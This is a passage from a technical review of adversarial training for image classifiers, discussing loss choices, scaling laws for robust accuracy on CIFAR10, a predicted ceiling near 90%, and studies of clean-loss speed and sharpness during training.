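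The training recipe departs from the theory in other ways. The loss is TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its worst perturbed copy. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with about 91%, and gives each of the nine other classes about 1%. The loss on an image is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)\approx4.5$. Larger gaps raise the loss, so it does not drive the weights to grow without bound even if the network fits every perturbed image. Weight decay also limits their growth. The recipe also uses momentum and a running average of the weights, whereas the theorem for nonlinear networks assumes plain gradient flow.

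### Beyond the threshold radius

In a linear classifier, the weights settle at finite values when the attack radius is above the threshold $\gamma_p$. By analogy, the weights of a large network may also settle at finite values when training never fits the perturbed data, but no theorem proves this.

Part of the linear argument carries over directly to homogeneous networks. Scaling up the weights of such a network multiplies all its attacked scores by the same factor. If some of these scores are negative, the loss on those examples grows without limit, so for a given direction of the weights, the average loss is lowest at a finite weight norm. Suppose a network with two classes gives 74% of the attacked examples a score of $s$ and the other 26% a score of $-s$. The average logistic loss is lowest at $s=\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$, where it is 0.57. Doubling the scale raises it to 0.66. If only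 one attacked example in a thousand is misclassified, the loss is lowest at $s\approx6.9$.

The loss function matters more above the threshold. Below it, the exponential and logistic losses lead a linear classifier to the same direction, because both eventually concentrate on the examples with the lowest scores. Above it, examples with negative scores keep contributing, and the two losses weight them very differently. An example with score $-3$ has about 55 times as much influence on the gradient as one with score $+1$ under the exponential loss, but about 3.5 times as much under the logistic loss. The coefficient of the TRADES penalty, the smoothing and the weight decay also change the solution, so one would not expect all these runs to reach the same robust max-margin solution.

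The rest of the analogy is weaker. A finite minimiser need not be unique in a network, and some networks can approach their lowest loss only as their weights diverge. Failure to fit the perturbed data also does not prove that the radius is above the threshold beyond which no setting of the weights fits, because training may have stopped too early. In that case, the result also depends on the starting weights, the schedule and the stopping time.

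Adding training points to a linear problem can lower the margin $\gamma_p$ but never raise it, so a given perturbation radius is more likely to exceed the margin as the dataset grows. Similarly, a radius at which a network of fixed size can robustly fit 50,000 images may be too large for 300 million.

### Robust accuracy against data, model size and compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the size of the network from 36 to 266 million weights, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether training included a million synthetic images. Taking the best run at each level of compute, they fitted

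$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \propto\ (\text{training operations})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, for instance from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

By this law, raising their best result from 60.14% to the 71% that others had already published would take about 16 million times as much compute. The published result took far less, so the law describes their particular range of choices, not adversarial training in general. The main difference is that they used at most a million synthetic images, while the strongest methods of the time used up to 50 million. Their own runs also improved faster with compute when they included synthetic data.

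They also tried to reproduce a published network with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but reached only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. According to their scaling law, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times as much compute, so unexplained implementation details can affect robust accuracy more than a large increase in scale.

The choice of loss and weight averaging mattered a lot without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made these choices matter less and network size matter more. This limits what we can infer from the linear case, which shows that the loss affects the solution but not by how much.

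Bartoldson and colleagues modelled data and network size separately. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of varying quality. Each network saw almost every image only once. Their main formula for the adversarial test loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted exponents. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the losses of runs on two generators that they had left out of the fit.

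A training run takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, compared with $6ND$ for a language model, because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image and each training step includes ten attack steps. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in network size $N$ helps as much as a 1% increase in the number of images $D$. With good synthetic data, the best values of both grow roughly like the square root of compute, so with four times the compute, the network should be twice as large and trained on twice as many images. With the worst generator, a larger share of the compute should go to the network, since additional poor images help less.

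By this measure, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with the same compute, about one point more. The record of 73.71% also used more compute, over $10^{21}$ operations.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds diminishing returns in related networks, whose output provably can't change faster than their input. Each doubling of the training set helps less than the one before unless the network grows too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that error rates fall steadily, by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But it tests networks on random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than worst-case attacks.

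### A ceiling near 90%

According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR10 levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times as many as the record run used.

The predicted plateau depends partly on the formula used to fit the data. The paper also fits a plain power law with no floor, meaning no minimum loss. For one of the better generators, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, while the formula with a floor predicts 0.61 and can never go below 0.56. Both formulas fit the completed runs. Those runs end well below 80% robust accuracy, so they can't establish a ceiling at 90%.

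A small study of human performance provides separate evidence. The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then classified those images. The three people were right on about 64% on average. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

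Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. Of these, 39% appeared to show a different class, and most human judges made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

The match between 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The judges were a few members of the team, and they saw images designed to fool this particular network. Fooling a more robust network might require more meaningful changes to the images, which would make more of them invalid. Still, the study supports the weaker claim that 100% is the wrong target at this radius.

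Preliminary evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that attacks create invalid images during training too, which matters for the theory's assumption. If the perturbation ball around a picture of a horse contains what looks like a deer, fitting the whole ball means learning to classify that deer as a horse. A large enough network could memorise this for a fixed training set, but on unlimited data it conflicts with classifying real deer correctly.

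### Clean loss on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues trained small networks to separate handwritten 2s from 9s and found that adversarial training made the clean loss fall faster, but less so in wider networks. The paper gives the three network widths as 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256. Every run used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images and a constant step size of $10^{-5}$, and the attack was PGD with 20 steps of size 0.01.

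Their explanation is that wider networks have a larger margin at the hidden layer, which fits the linear formulas. In those formulas, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 eventually makes the weights twice as long as clean training does when the margin is 1, but only 1.33 times as long when the margin is 2.

Another experiment, with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, partly agrees with their explanation. At every width, a larger radius made both the clean training loss and the clean test loss fall faster. But the experiment varied the radius and not the margin, so it doesn't show that the margin explains the effect of width. Wider networks may also learn faster at this step size, which leaves less to gain.

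The step size is a problem for the whole comparison. In the linear model, an $\ell_2$ attack speeds up training mainly by multiplying the clean gradient, much like taking larger steps. At a step size as small as $10^{-5}$, almost anything that enlarges the gradient will look faster. A fair test would give clean training its own best step size. The $\ell_2$ runs raise another doubt because they used a radius of 2.8, but 20 attack steps could move an image at most 0.2 from where the attack started if each step had an $\ell_2$ length of 0.01.

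### Curvature during training

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and no momentum overshoots when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In clean training of networks with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to this limit and then hovers there.

Feng and Paudice found a different pattern under adversarial training. Sharpness first rose, as in clean training, but then began to oscillate and drifted down, ending well below $2/\eta$. They trained four small networks on 1,000 CIFAR10 images from four classes: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, a residual one and a vision transformer. Each had between 293,000 and 854,000 weights. The attacks were FGSM or PGD, with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2/255 to 4/255 or $\ell_2$ radii of 28/255 to 112/255. Sharpness followed the same pattern on house-number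 images and with 600 or 800 training images.

Changing the data at every step isn't enough to cause the drift. When Feng and Paudice added small random perturbations to the images instead of adversarial ones, the sharpness of the convolutional network behaved as it does in clean training.

Their explanation uses a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that predicts $b(a+z)$ from a single number $z$. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. The loss $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. An attacker can shift the input by up to $\varepsilon$, and the worst shift has the same sign as $a$, which gives

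$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(b(a+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(|b|\,(|a|+\varepsilon)\big).$$

Without an attack, every point with $ab=0$ is a minimum. Gradient descent starts from a large $b$, with $b^2-a^2$ above $2/\eta$, and drives $a$ towards zero, where the sharpness is $b^2$. As long as $b^2$ is above $2/\eta$, $a$ keeps overshooting zero, and each overshoot shrinks $b$ slightly. Once $b^2$ falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillations die out and $b$ stops changing, so the final sharpness is close to $2/\eta$.

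Under attack, the loss is zero only at $b=0$. Each step reduces $b$ even when $a$ is zero, because the attacker can exploit any remaining sensitivity to the input. So $b$ shrinks to zero, and the final sharpness is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. Feng and Paudice prove that this is at most of order $\eta+\varepsilon^2$, provided that the step size is small enough and training never lands exactly on a kink of the loss. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, clean training ends with a sharpness close to 200. Adversarial training ends with a sharpness of about 0.01, because $a$ also shrinks to zero in this example.

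The model may explain the drift, since $b$ is both the sensitivity to the input, which the attack penalises, and the source of the curvature. However, a real classifier can't remove its sensitivity to the input altogether, because it has to tell images apart, whereas the model only has to fit a target of zero.

The network experiments use the squared loss, which has no exponential tail, so they don't test which direction the weights converge to. They are relevant, though, to the assumption of infinitely small steps in the theorems for nonlinear networks. The adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the same time as the sharpness, while still falling over longer periods. This happened even though the sharpness stayed well below $2/\eta$, where one might expect gradient descent to follow the gradient flow closely and the loss to fall steadily. Kinks in the loss could explain the oscillation.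 Feng and Paudice measure curvature with the adversarial examples held fixed, so their measure misses the jumps in the gradient that occur when the worst perturbation switches. Such jumps also make the loss rise repeatedly in their linear example.

These results seem to conflict with Xu and Zhang's account of robust overfitting, in which a high learning rate keeps curvature from rising past its limit until the rate drops. Here curvature leaves the limit while the learning rate stays constant. The two sets of experiments differ in loss, attack radius, batch size and learning rate schedule, so both patterns could be real. Measuring sharpness in a full-size run before and after a learning rate cut, with batch noise removed, would help determine whether they are.
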